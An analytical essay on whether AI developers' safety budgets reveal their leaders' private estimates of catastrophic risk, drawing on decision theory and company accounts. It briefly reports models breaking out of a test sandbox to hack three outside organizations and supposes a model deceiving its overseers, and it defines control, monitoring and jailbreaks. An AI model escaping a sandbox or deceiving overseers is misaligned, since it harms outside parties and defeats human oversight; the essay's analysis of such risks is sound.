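# What AI developers' safety spending reveals about their private beliefs about risk

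## The question and the basic argument

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also pay people to keep those models from doing harm. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have said publicly that advanced AI could kill most people or take control away from them, and some have estimated the probability. The same leaders direct most of their companies' resources to building stronger models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how this left lawmakers, investors and the public asking why anyone would race towards a technology whose own builders think it could destroy everyone.

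Many people infer what AI developers' leaders believe about risk from what their companies spend on safety. Some argue that the leaders' warnings must be insincere, because nobody who saw a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would spend so little on preventing it. Others argue that a company would not pay for safety teams unless its leaders were really afraid. The two groups disagree about whether the spending is small or large, but both assume that it shows what the leaders think. That assumption needs more support than either group usually gives it.

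### What leaders have said

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Here the claim is usually that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and people in the industry call their credence in it "p(doom)".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the best-known figures. By June 2025 he had given a range of 10 to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). On 17 September 2025 he told a conference that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance of their going really well, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. The estimate from Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has varied between 10 and 20 percent, a range that Shontell (2026) cited alongside Amodei's in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the odds "very low" but declined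 to offer even a range in TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), published on 30 July. Six weeks later he said that a 10 percent risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", and that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Altman's two remarks are consistent, since the first is about how large the risk is and the second is about how much risk he would tolerate.

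The figures are not all estimates of the same outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Amodei's 25 percent is for things going very badly, so his probability of extinction could be much lower. Anyone who compares a stated figure with a safety budget first has to decide which outcome the figure is for.

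Leaders may also state a higher estimate of the risk than they privately hold. Warning that a product could end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more heavily. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives grow very rich. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the interviewer put to Amodei the cynic's view that "this is all marketing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentioned accusations of hype, of "doomerism" and of seeking regulation for his own company's benefit.

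But a leader can also have reasons to understate the figure, because frightened customers and regulators are bad for business. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his posts and the replies from other staff. In the same week, Amodei said in an interview carried by CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. He was calling for a slowdown, so he presumably meant that the industry had played the risks down. Altman once said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (2026) revived the line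 a few weeks before Altman called the odds very low. His words alone don't show whether he changed his mind, was joking the first time, or has to talk differently as the head of a very large company.

Developers may also have no exact private estimate of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that people who give such numbers are "really just making a wild guess", a remark Axios quoted. Inside a company, "10 percent" can be a way of saying that people are deeply uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

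Direct evidence on private views is thin. Senator Ted Cruz said that Musk gave him odds of 10 to 20 percent, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). This matches Musk's public figure, but the account is second-hand, and a conversation with a senator is hardly private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Admitting the lack of a plan would be odd marketing, though some readers took the reply for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Still, Hubinger is one employee, and his sincerity does not establish that others are sincere.

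### What counts as safety spending

Such doubts make spending attractive as evidence, because it is harder for a leader to tailor a budget to an audience than to tailor a statement, which costs nothing.

*Safety resources* are the money, staff, computing power, time and revenue that a developer uses or gives up to reduce harm from its models. Time and revenue count because a company that holds back a finished model for two months of testing gives up both for safety, even though the delay doesn't appear on any invoice.

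Developers put these resources into several kinds of work:

- *Alignment research* is work on getting a model's goals and conduct to match what its developers intend. A model whose goals do not match is *misaligned*.
- *Interpretability* is the study of the computations inside a model, with the aim of finding out why it behaves as it does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared it to "doing an MRI on the models", in remarks that Windows Central quoted.
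- *Control* means safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned. A developer might have a second system watch everything the model does, or require a person to approve risky actions.
- *Sandboxing* means running a model in a closed computing environment, so that its actions cannot reach outside systems.
- *Safeguards against misuse* keep people from using a model to do harm, for instance by blocking requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

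This work can fail in concrete ways. Sandboxing is meant to keep a test inside the test environment, but in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organizations during testing (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

### The argument in five premises

Neighbors who watch a homeowner raise her house on stilts conclude that she expects a flood. The inference feels immediate, but it has several parts. For an AI developer they are these:

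1. Observers can see what the developer spends on safety.
2. The developer chose that spending to serve its aims.
3. Observers know what those aims are.
4. Observers know how well the developer thinks safety work works.
5. No other motive explains the spending.

Therefore the spending shows the developer's credence in catastrophe.

If all five premises hold, only the leaders' credence could make the spending higher or lower, so an observer can infer that credence from the spending. The argument has the same form whether the spending is high or low. But each premise is open to doubt, and the leaders themselves have given grounds for doubting most of them.

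Safety spending is hard to measure from outside a company. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $750 billion in computing commitments when it filed to sell shares, but that total does not show how much computing is for safety experiments rather than training stronger models or serving customers. Amodei has written that Anthropic always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That could mean 10 percent or 40 percent, and he counts informing the public and advocating regulation as well as research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also says that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders will underestimate safety resources if they cannot see those sacrifices, and overestimate them if they accept a company's own generous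 count.

The argument also assumes that somebody chose the total to serve the developer's aims. But a developer has no single credence, because it is made up of thousands of people who disagree. Its safety budget may come from bargaining between departments, from adding a little to last year's figure, or from watching what competitors do. The figure is then evidence about the bargain or the competitors, and it need not match anyone's credence. Outside pressure has a similar effect. Musk told *The Economist* that he could not stop the advance of AI and robots even if he wanted to, according to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese-language account of the interview. Someone who thinks that way may regard much of his company's course as forced on him.

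Musk is also the best illustration of why the aims matter. When the interviewer asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding and killing him, he said yes, and that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely. In July 2025 he had said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be "alive to see it happen". Altman, by contrast, told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would disappoint his investors if he had to pause or stop. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. None of the three has had to prove these statements. But if all three are sincere and each puts the risk at 15 percent, they would still choose very different budgets, and an observer who assumed that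 Musk shared Thomas's aims would wrongly conclude from Musk's budget that he did not believe in the risk.

Observers can be misled in much the same way if they don't know how effective a developer thinks safety work is. Hubinger says that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that there is no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. A leader who inferred from this that more money would achieve little might spend modestly despite being terrified. Another might think the problem nearly solved and gladly pay to finish the job, despite thinking catastrophe much less likely. Observers could easily conclude that the second leader was more worried.

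Developers may also spend on safety to attract recruits and customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. He sees this as a reason for optimism, because competitors then copy the practice. But it complicates the inference from spending to belief, since a developer with no fear of catastrophe could pay for the same practice to win the same recruits. Low spending can also have causes unrelated to beliefs about risk, such as a shortage of people able to do the work.

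If a premise fails, the developer may still believe what the observer concludes. But the spending would also fit other credences, and the observer would need a further reason to prefer one of them.

### Likely, near and preventable

Even if all five premises held, there would be some doubt about which belief the spending showed. Observers conflate three beliefs, though a developer could hold one without the others: that catastrophe is likely, that it is near, and that spending can prevent it.

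Amodei's 25 percent is a probability with no date attached. In September 2026 he said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Coxon expected "quite scary" capabilities over about the same period. An internet takeover is far less severe than extinction, and a person could think the first quite probable within a year and the second remote. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, came closer to addressing likelihood and timing together. He saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

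A developer's safety spending depends partly on when it expects the danger to arrive, and expecting it sooner does not always mean spending more. A developer that expects the danger in twenty years can consistently put growth first and safety later. One that expects it next year has to act now, but has little use for a research program that needs five years to produce results.

How much to spend on safety depends most directly on whether spending can prevent the catastrophe. A leader who puts the risk at 2 percent and thinks another billion dollars would halve it has a strong safety reason to spend the money, while one who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks the billion would leave it there has none. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but remains optimistic because he thinks humanity is more likely to rally against the risk as it rises.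 He can therefore think disaster is probable if nobody acts but improbable overall, and a single p(doom) figure would hide the difference. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Among those choices he gives great weight to time, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used it for alignment work. A leader who believes this has reason to pay for delay as well as for researchers, and most of the cost of delay is lost revenue.

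## Recovering beliefs from choices

This argument uses a method economists call *revealed preference*, inferring what people want or believe from what they choose rather than what they say. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, when economists explained purchases by "utility", the satisfaction a buyer gets from a good. Samuelson thought this explanation was circular, because economists could observe utility only through the purchases it was supposed to explain. He hoped to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Alan Isaac's lecture notes).

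Samuelson's method needed only prices and purchases. A shopper who can afford either of two baskets and buys the first has revealed that she prefers it. An economist who watched her shop at many prices could work out her ranking of the baskets and predict what she would buy at new prices. Samuelson wanted to avoid claims about minds, but people who infer a developer's beliefs from its safety budget use his method to make such claims.

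An AI developer's choices are harder to interpret than the shopper's. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, called even Samuelson's version "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal", because researchers rarely see one person choose under many different budgets. Outsiders see at most a few years of a developer's safety spending. Unlike the shopper, who knows what is in each basket, a developer does not know how great the danger is or what its safety work will achieve, so its choice depends on its beliefs as well as its wants.

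### Reading a credence off a bet

The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that one could measure people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. The statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea in the 1930s, and another statistician, Leonard Savage, gave the theory its standard form in 1954.

Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if a certain event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a woman will pay up to 20 dollars for it. At that price she could gain 80 dollars or lose 20, and she thinks the chance of the gain balances the chance of the loss. If *p* is her credence in the event, then 80 × *p* = 20 × (1 − *p*), so *p* is 20 percent.

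The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. If it is worth *a* times as much after the event as otherwise, the equation becomes 80 × *a* × *p* = 20 × (1 − *p*), and the same 20-dollar bid fits very different credences:

| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't | Credence of someone who pays at most 20 dollars |
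|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A tenth as much | 71% |

For human extinction, *a* is zero because nobody would be left to collect, so the ticket is worthless even to someone certain that extinction will happen. A catastrophe that people survived could raise or lower *a*, since savings might be especially valuable in a ruined economy or might buy nothing.

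Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win, but dreads it so much that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She won't bet on him at any price. An observer who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she thought he had no chance.

Decision theorists know this problem best from a case that the economist Robert Aumann described in a letter to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so his wife has reason to want his honest opinion, and he thinks the odds are even. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, his bets will make her death look only one-third likely. If he would care about nothing after her death, his bets will make it look as if he gives her death zero probability. In both cases his choices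 satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistent betting, so an observer couldn't detect the error from his choices. This problem is called *state-dependent utility*, because the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which he receives it.

Savage replied by redescribing the prizes as packages, such as "50 dollars and the operation has failed", whose value as a whole does not vary. But his method then requires Mr. Smith to rank gambles that cannot exist, including one that gives him "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" even if his wife dies.

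Moving the payment earlier solves part of the problem. Suppose a man takes 80 dollars today and promises to pay back 100 in a year if humanity is still here. If he values money equally now and in a year, he expects to gain only if he thinks the chance of extinction within the year is above 20 percent. But a man who is short of cash might take the same deal as a loan at 25 percent interest, without fearing extinction at all.

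### Credence multiplied by loss

Safety spending differs from a bet because a developer that pays for safety research is trying to change the outcome rather than profit from it. A man might refuse to bet a dollar on his wife's death and still sell his house to hire her a better surgeon. Similarly, a developer can have good reason to pay to prevent extinction even though money would be useless once everyone was dead.

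How much a developer will pay for safety work depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, how much of the risk the work would remove, and its *private loss*, the part of a catastrophe's cost that the developer counts when it decides. For example, two developers might both think a safety program would remove a tenth of the risk. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent but cares little about outsiders, so it counts a loss of 50 billion dollars, most of it to its own shareholders. The second puts the chance at 1 percent but also counts harm to everyone else, so its private loss is 1 trillion dollars. Each has an expected loss of 10 billion dollars and would pay up to 1 billion for the program, even though the first thinks catastrophe is 20 times as likely.

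More data of the same kind would not help. If someone offered both developers a hundred other safety programs, and the developers agreed about how well each one worked, they would make the same choice every time. Economists call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well, however much data there are. Jacques Drèze, who began working on the problem in the 1950s, says it arises because probabilities and values enter the calculation only as products. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane discussed it in 1990, and Edi Karni has spent much of his career trying to solve it.

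An observer can separate the probability a developer gives to catastrophe from the loss it expects by assuming something about one of them. Decision theorists usually assume that values stay the same in every state of the world, though Karni objects in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that this "entails substantial loss of generality". The equivalent for AI would be to assume that every developer assigns the same loss to a catastrophe. Without such an assumption, very little follows from the choices. Baccelli thinks the only safe conclusion is that a person who cares what she receives in some event must give that event a probability above zero. By the same reasoning, a developer that pays for work whose only use is preventing catastrophe must think catastrophe is possible.

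Drèze is more hopeful about cases in which the probabilities can change. He imagines a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm builds in the Atlantic. The sailor may cross safely, suffer minor damage or lose his mast, and a theorist can't separate his probabilities from his values using only his bets on these outcomes. But the sailor could also take on a volunteer crew, which would make losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, with the weather office supplying the probability of each possible report. If his feelings about each outcome don't depend on how it came about, the theorist could separate the two factors by seeing how his preferences among bets changed with the crew and with the forecast, but would need both.

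An AI developer can also change the risk, and it learns more over time. If it doubled its safety budget the week after a test in which a model deceived its overseers, observers could reasonably suppose that its beliefs had changed rather than its values. They would learn the direction of the change but not what the developer believed before. Even then, the developer might have concluded that safety work is more useful than it had thought, rather than that the risk is higher. No body like the weather office supplies agreed probabilities for such news.

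A person's influence over an event can also distort the inference. In another of Drèze's examples, which Baccelli retells, someone offers an archer 100 dollars if he misses a target. The archer can accept and miss on purpose, so accepting doesn't show that he doubts his aim. The leaders of an AI company can similarly influence the outcome they are estimating, so a low estimate may, like Pichai's optimism, already assume a strong response to the danger.

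### Asking people instead

Manski's solution is to ask people for their probabilities. He makes the case with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining selfish or fair-minded aims with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four are entirely selfish and do so because they think a lower offer is too likely to be rejected.

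Researchers who misjudge people's beliefs can also mistake them for being indifferent to something they care about. Manski found that if young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much schooling will raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns. Critics of AI developers could make the same mistake. A critic who puts the risk at 50 percent, and assumes that a developer's leaders do too, will read a small safety budget as callousness when it may only reflect a lower estimate.

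Economists have often assumed that people know the true probabilities, which leaves only their preferences to infer from their choices. Manski finds this implausible even for schooling, since experts disagree about how much it raises earnings. The assumption is much less plausible for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of past cases to learn from.

Many economists distrusted Manski's remedy of asking people what they expect. They thought one should believe only what people do, since people lose money when they choose badly but not when they answer falsely. Manski looked for evidence to justify this distrust and found little. In 1946 Fritz Machlup had criticized economists who interviewed businessmen about their expected costs and revenues, and later studies found that consumers' vague verbal answers about their household finances predicted their purchases poorly. But in 1966 Thomas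 Juster reported that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than a plain yes or no. Since the 1990s large surveys have asked the public for such probabilities, and respondents use the whole scale from 0 to 100, mostly rounding to the nearest 5.

These results show that people can put numbers on their expectations. They are weaker evidence that people will be honest when they have something to gain by lying. A family has little reason to mislead an interviewer when it says it will probably buy a car, but a chief executive who gives a probability of extinction may want to influence the investors, regulators and recruits who hear it. An anonymous survey of a developer's staff would be closer to what Manski has in mind. He also suggests letting people answer with a range when they are unsure, as Amodei did when he said 10 to 25 percent.

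Karni and David Schmeidler found a way to combine questions with bets. They would ask Mr. Smith to compare imaginary lotteries over packages such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", with every probability stated. Because he is given the probabilities, his answers depend only on his values, which a theorist can then use to work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. The drawback is that Mr. Smith can never make these choices, so the theorist has to trust what he says he would prefer, even though the theory was meant to make it unnecessary to ask people what they think. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way.

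If a leader states a credence of 25 percent and observers believe him, they can use his budget to study the other factors that affect his spending. A small budget would then suggest that he counts only a small part of the loss, expects little from safety work, or is prevented from spending more.

### Allowing for mistakes

All of this assumes that people choose sensibly, given what they want and believe. But a developer might badly want to avoid catastrophe, believe it likely, and still spend too little because its leaders put off unpleasant decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer cannot work out a person's preferences and mistakes together from behavior without further assumptions, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

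"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides the explanation of behavior into a *reward function*, which lists what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions, well or badly. Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because one can always define a planner that produces that behavior whatever the person wants. If a developer has a small safety budget, its leaders could therefore care little about safety and plan well, or care a great deal and plan badly. They may even want a catastrophe but plan too badly to cause one.

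Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. If a person wants one thing and pursues it with a mixture of skill and error, the same behavior fits someone who wants exactly the opposite and gets every decision backwards. The second explanation takes only a slightly longer program, since it just reverses two signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person only wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation takes more code because it has to describe her particular biases in detail. All of their results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

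The same choice can follow from opposite beliefs if the aims behind it also differ. In a poker game, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Someone who could see her reasoning would know which explanation was right. This is one attraction of a company's internal documents, which may show the reasoning behind its choices.

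People often agree about one another's motives despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable decision. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that nobody could have learned them from behavior alone. Nearly everyone would rightly reject the idea that a developer's leaders long for catastrophe, though a budget alone could not rule it out. People agree much less about whether an intelligent executive could see a 20 percent chance of disaster and fail to act on it. Anyone who thinks that impossible will take a small safety budget as a sign of disbelief, but people who have watched someone clever ignore a medical diagnosis may not.

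Observers can sometimes infer what people want or believe from their choices by assuming that they make a specific mistake. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a man who, after seeing a coin land heads six times in a row, arranges to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he swaps the fruits. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, believing that a run of heads makes tails more likely, then he prefers blueberries. If he simply enjoys betting on a change, his choices show nothing about his taste in fruit. For a developer, an observer might assume that its leaders give a loss five years away half its proper weight. The observer could correct for that, but would need evidence from outside the budget to support the figure.

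### Whose belief a budget could reveal

Savage's theory is about one person with one set of probabilities, but a company's budget usually comes from several people who disagree. Suppose that a developer's founders put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, its investors at 1 percent and its staff at 30 percent. Suppose also that each group wants to spend 100 million dollars on safety for every percentage point of risk. The founders then want a budget of 1 billion dollars, the investors 100 million and the staff 3 billion. If they compromise by giving the founders' figure a weight of 40 percent, the investors' 50 percent and the staff's 10 percent, the budget comes to 750 million dollars.

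An observer who knew the rule of 100 million dollars per percentage point would calculate a credence of 7.5 percent, which nobody at the company holds. Suppose rivals then start hiring away the staff, which raises the staff's weight in the bargain to 20 percent and lowers the investors' to 40. The budget rises to 1.04 billion dollars and the calculated credence to 10.4 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, but the company looks more worried, and the calculated credence happens to be close to the founders' own.

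One could still call 7.5 percent the company's belief, in the sense that the company spends as a single person with that credence would. That may be enough for a regulator to predict next year's budget, as long as the bargain holds. But it doesn't help an observer judge whether the founders mean their warnings. That requires knowing who set the budget and who could have overruled them. If the founders control a majority of the votes and set the budget themselves, the 7.5 percent is much better evidence of what they think than the same figure from a company where investors had to approve the budget.

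## What is known about safety spending

No leading developer appears to publish its safety budget. The closest figure is a percentage that Anthropic released in September 2026, which covers one week of its use of computing power, or *compute*. Otherwise, observers have a count of publications, grades for safety practices, and company accounts that don't separate safety from other costs.

### Company accounts

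Most of the public figures concern Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. It got this total by adding the $4.5 billion in revenue and the $5.2 billion operating loss that Anthropic expected, according to The Information. Training models cost $4.1 billion, according to the same reporting. The gross margin was 40 percent, so serving customers cost 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

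Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because they rest on second-hand reports of a projection. The bigger problem here is that safety spending could fall under any of the three categories. Compute for alignment experiments probably falls under training, the cost of screening customers' requests under serving them, and researchers' salaries under the remainder. Epoch AI had better data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Z.ai spent $183 million of its $312 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million of $314 million in the first nine months. Epoch AI's breakdown has no safety item for these companies either.

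Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, is a firmer source than press reports. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) used it to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Epoch AI similarly estimated that about 60 percent of compute spending in 2025 went to research.

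Anthropic does not divide the rest. In passages that Gan quotes, it calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says it assesses compute spending "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan concludes that developers don't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. Anthropic may therefore have had no safety figure to put in the filing.

The company also says that it buys most of its compute under commitments lasting several years, which it makes well before using the machines. Its total spending in 2026 therefore partly reflects what its leaders expected some years earlier. But because the compute is a single pool, they can move it between uses much more quickly. The split between safety and other work, which the accounts do not report, is therefore better evidence of what they think now than the total is.

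Revenue that a company gives up for safety is even harder to find. Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited the early availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up. Calculating any lost revenue would require an estimate of what those models would otherwise have earned.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for how much Anthropic spends on safety. A shortage of compute is a better one, because the company says demand for compute has usually exceeded its supply. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing does this.

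The filing also helps show whose beliefs the budget could reflect. After the sale, Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside investors could not outvote them. But a trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove a majority of the directors. The founders will therefore have a great deal of influence over the budget but not final authority over it.

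Outsiders know less about the other developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google and Meta each divide their chips between an AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products, and outsiders can't see how many go to each. Even if Google published what DeepMind spends on safety, outsiders couldn't say with much confidence what share of DeepMind's resources it was.

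### One week at Anthropic

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that the public track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. For the last measure, it examined its own compute use from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety research. For the research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent.

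Anthropic regards the 6 percent figure as a conservative estimate. It excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and models' answers. Anthropic also warned that the figure does not measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most capable models.

Safety's share of a company's resources can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in researchers or compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on safety, and each of the others uses four times as much compute as a safety researcher. Safety then has 20 percent of the researchers and 6 percent of the compute. An observer who saw only the compute figure might conclude that the company gives safety a low priority, while one who saw only the headcount might conclude the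 opposite.

The figure's main fault is how little it covers. A week with a big training run under way would give a lower share than a quiet week. Gan notes that the staff's labels for the work were only a best effort, and nobody outside the company has checked the labels. Anthropic calls the measurements a prototype and says that comparing developers would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Still, a company that only wanted to impress people could easily have counted the mixed work and the classifiers and published a much larger number.

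Anthropic's safety research used roughly 350 to 450 million dollars' worth of compute in the third quarter of 2026, if the percentage for the week in July held for the whole quarter and research and development took between 60 and 75 percent of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that spending at nearly 10 billion dollars for the quarter. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on compute for all purposes.

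The spending looks large in that comparison but small as a 6 percent share, and which figure to use depends on the question. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If the safety share stayed at 6 percent, safety spending would quadruple every year even if nobody became more worried, so the growth in dollars would not by itself show growing fear. Dollars are the better measure of whether a particular research program has enough money, since an experiment doesn't become more expensive because the company's revenue has grown.

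### What counts as safety

All such figures depend on which work counts as safety, and much of the work has more than one purpose. For example, training a model to follow instructions serves the aim of alignment research, because an assistant that does what its user meant is less likely to cause harm by pursuing something else. Developers also need this training to make a product that customers will buy. Safety and commercial benefits are therefore *joint products* of the same spending, and a developer could defend counting all of the cost as safety spending or none of it.

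Defenses against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help its developer has forbidden, are easier to classify as safety work because they don't make the model more capable. But a single filter may block both instructions for a biological weapon and obscene jokes about a customer's brand. An estimate of spending on catastrophic risks should include only part of that filter's cost, and its developers may not know how much.

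The *weights* of a model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards, so protecting them helps to keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments. But weights are also among a developer's most valuable trade secrets, and banks and drug companies protect their secrets without fearing a catastrophe. A researcher could count only the security beyond what an ordinary company would buy, but would have to guess how an ordinary company would protect such an unusual asset.

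The choices add up. Suppose a developer spends 10 billion dollars in a year, and an observer starts with the narrowest definition of safety and then adds one kind of work at a time:

| Work | Cost | Safety share if everything down to this line counts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and control research with no commercial use | $200 million | 2% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $100 million | 3% |
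| Defenses against jailbreaks and other misuse | $400 million | 7% |
| Security for model weights | $300 million | 10% |
| Training models to follow instructions | $1 billion | 20% |

The company's spending is the same in every row. Depending on the definition of safety, it can truthfully be described as devoting 2 percent of its budget to safety, as its critics might say, or 20 percent, as its press office might. If the observer also assumes, as in the earlier example of founders, investors and staff, that the company wants to spend 100 million dollars for every percentage point of risk, the narrowest definition implies that the company puts the risk at 2 percent, and the widest implies 20 percent.

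The percentage also depends on the denominator. If the company's research budget is 6 billion dollars and covers all five kinds of work, the same sums are between 3 and 33 percent of research spending.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, ran into these problems while designing a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. Under their plan, a company would log every task its chips perform, AI and human reviewers would sort the tasks, and an outside auditor would check the result. They found no crisp definition of capability work, so they count a task as capability work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer.

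Anthropic also left mixed work out of its safety figure. This rule makes sense for enforcing a slowdown, because a company could otherwise relabel its capability research as safety work and continue it. The rule is less suited to judging what a company's leaders believe, because it excludes any project that happened to improve the product, even if they funded it mainly out of fear. Counting all mixed work as safety would instead attribute to fear some spending they would have approved anyway.

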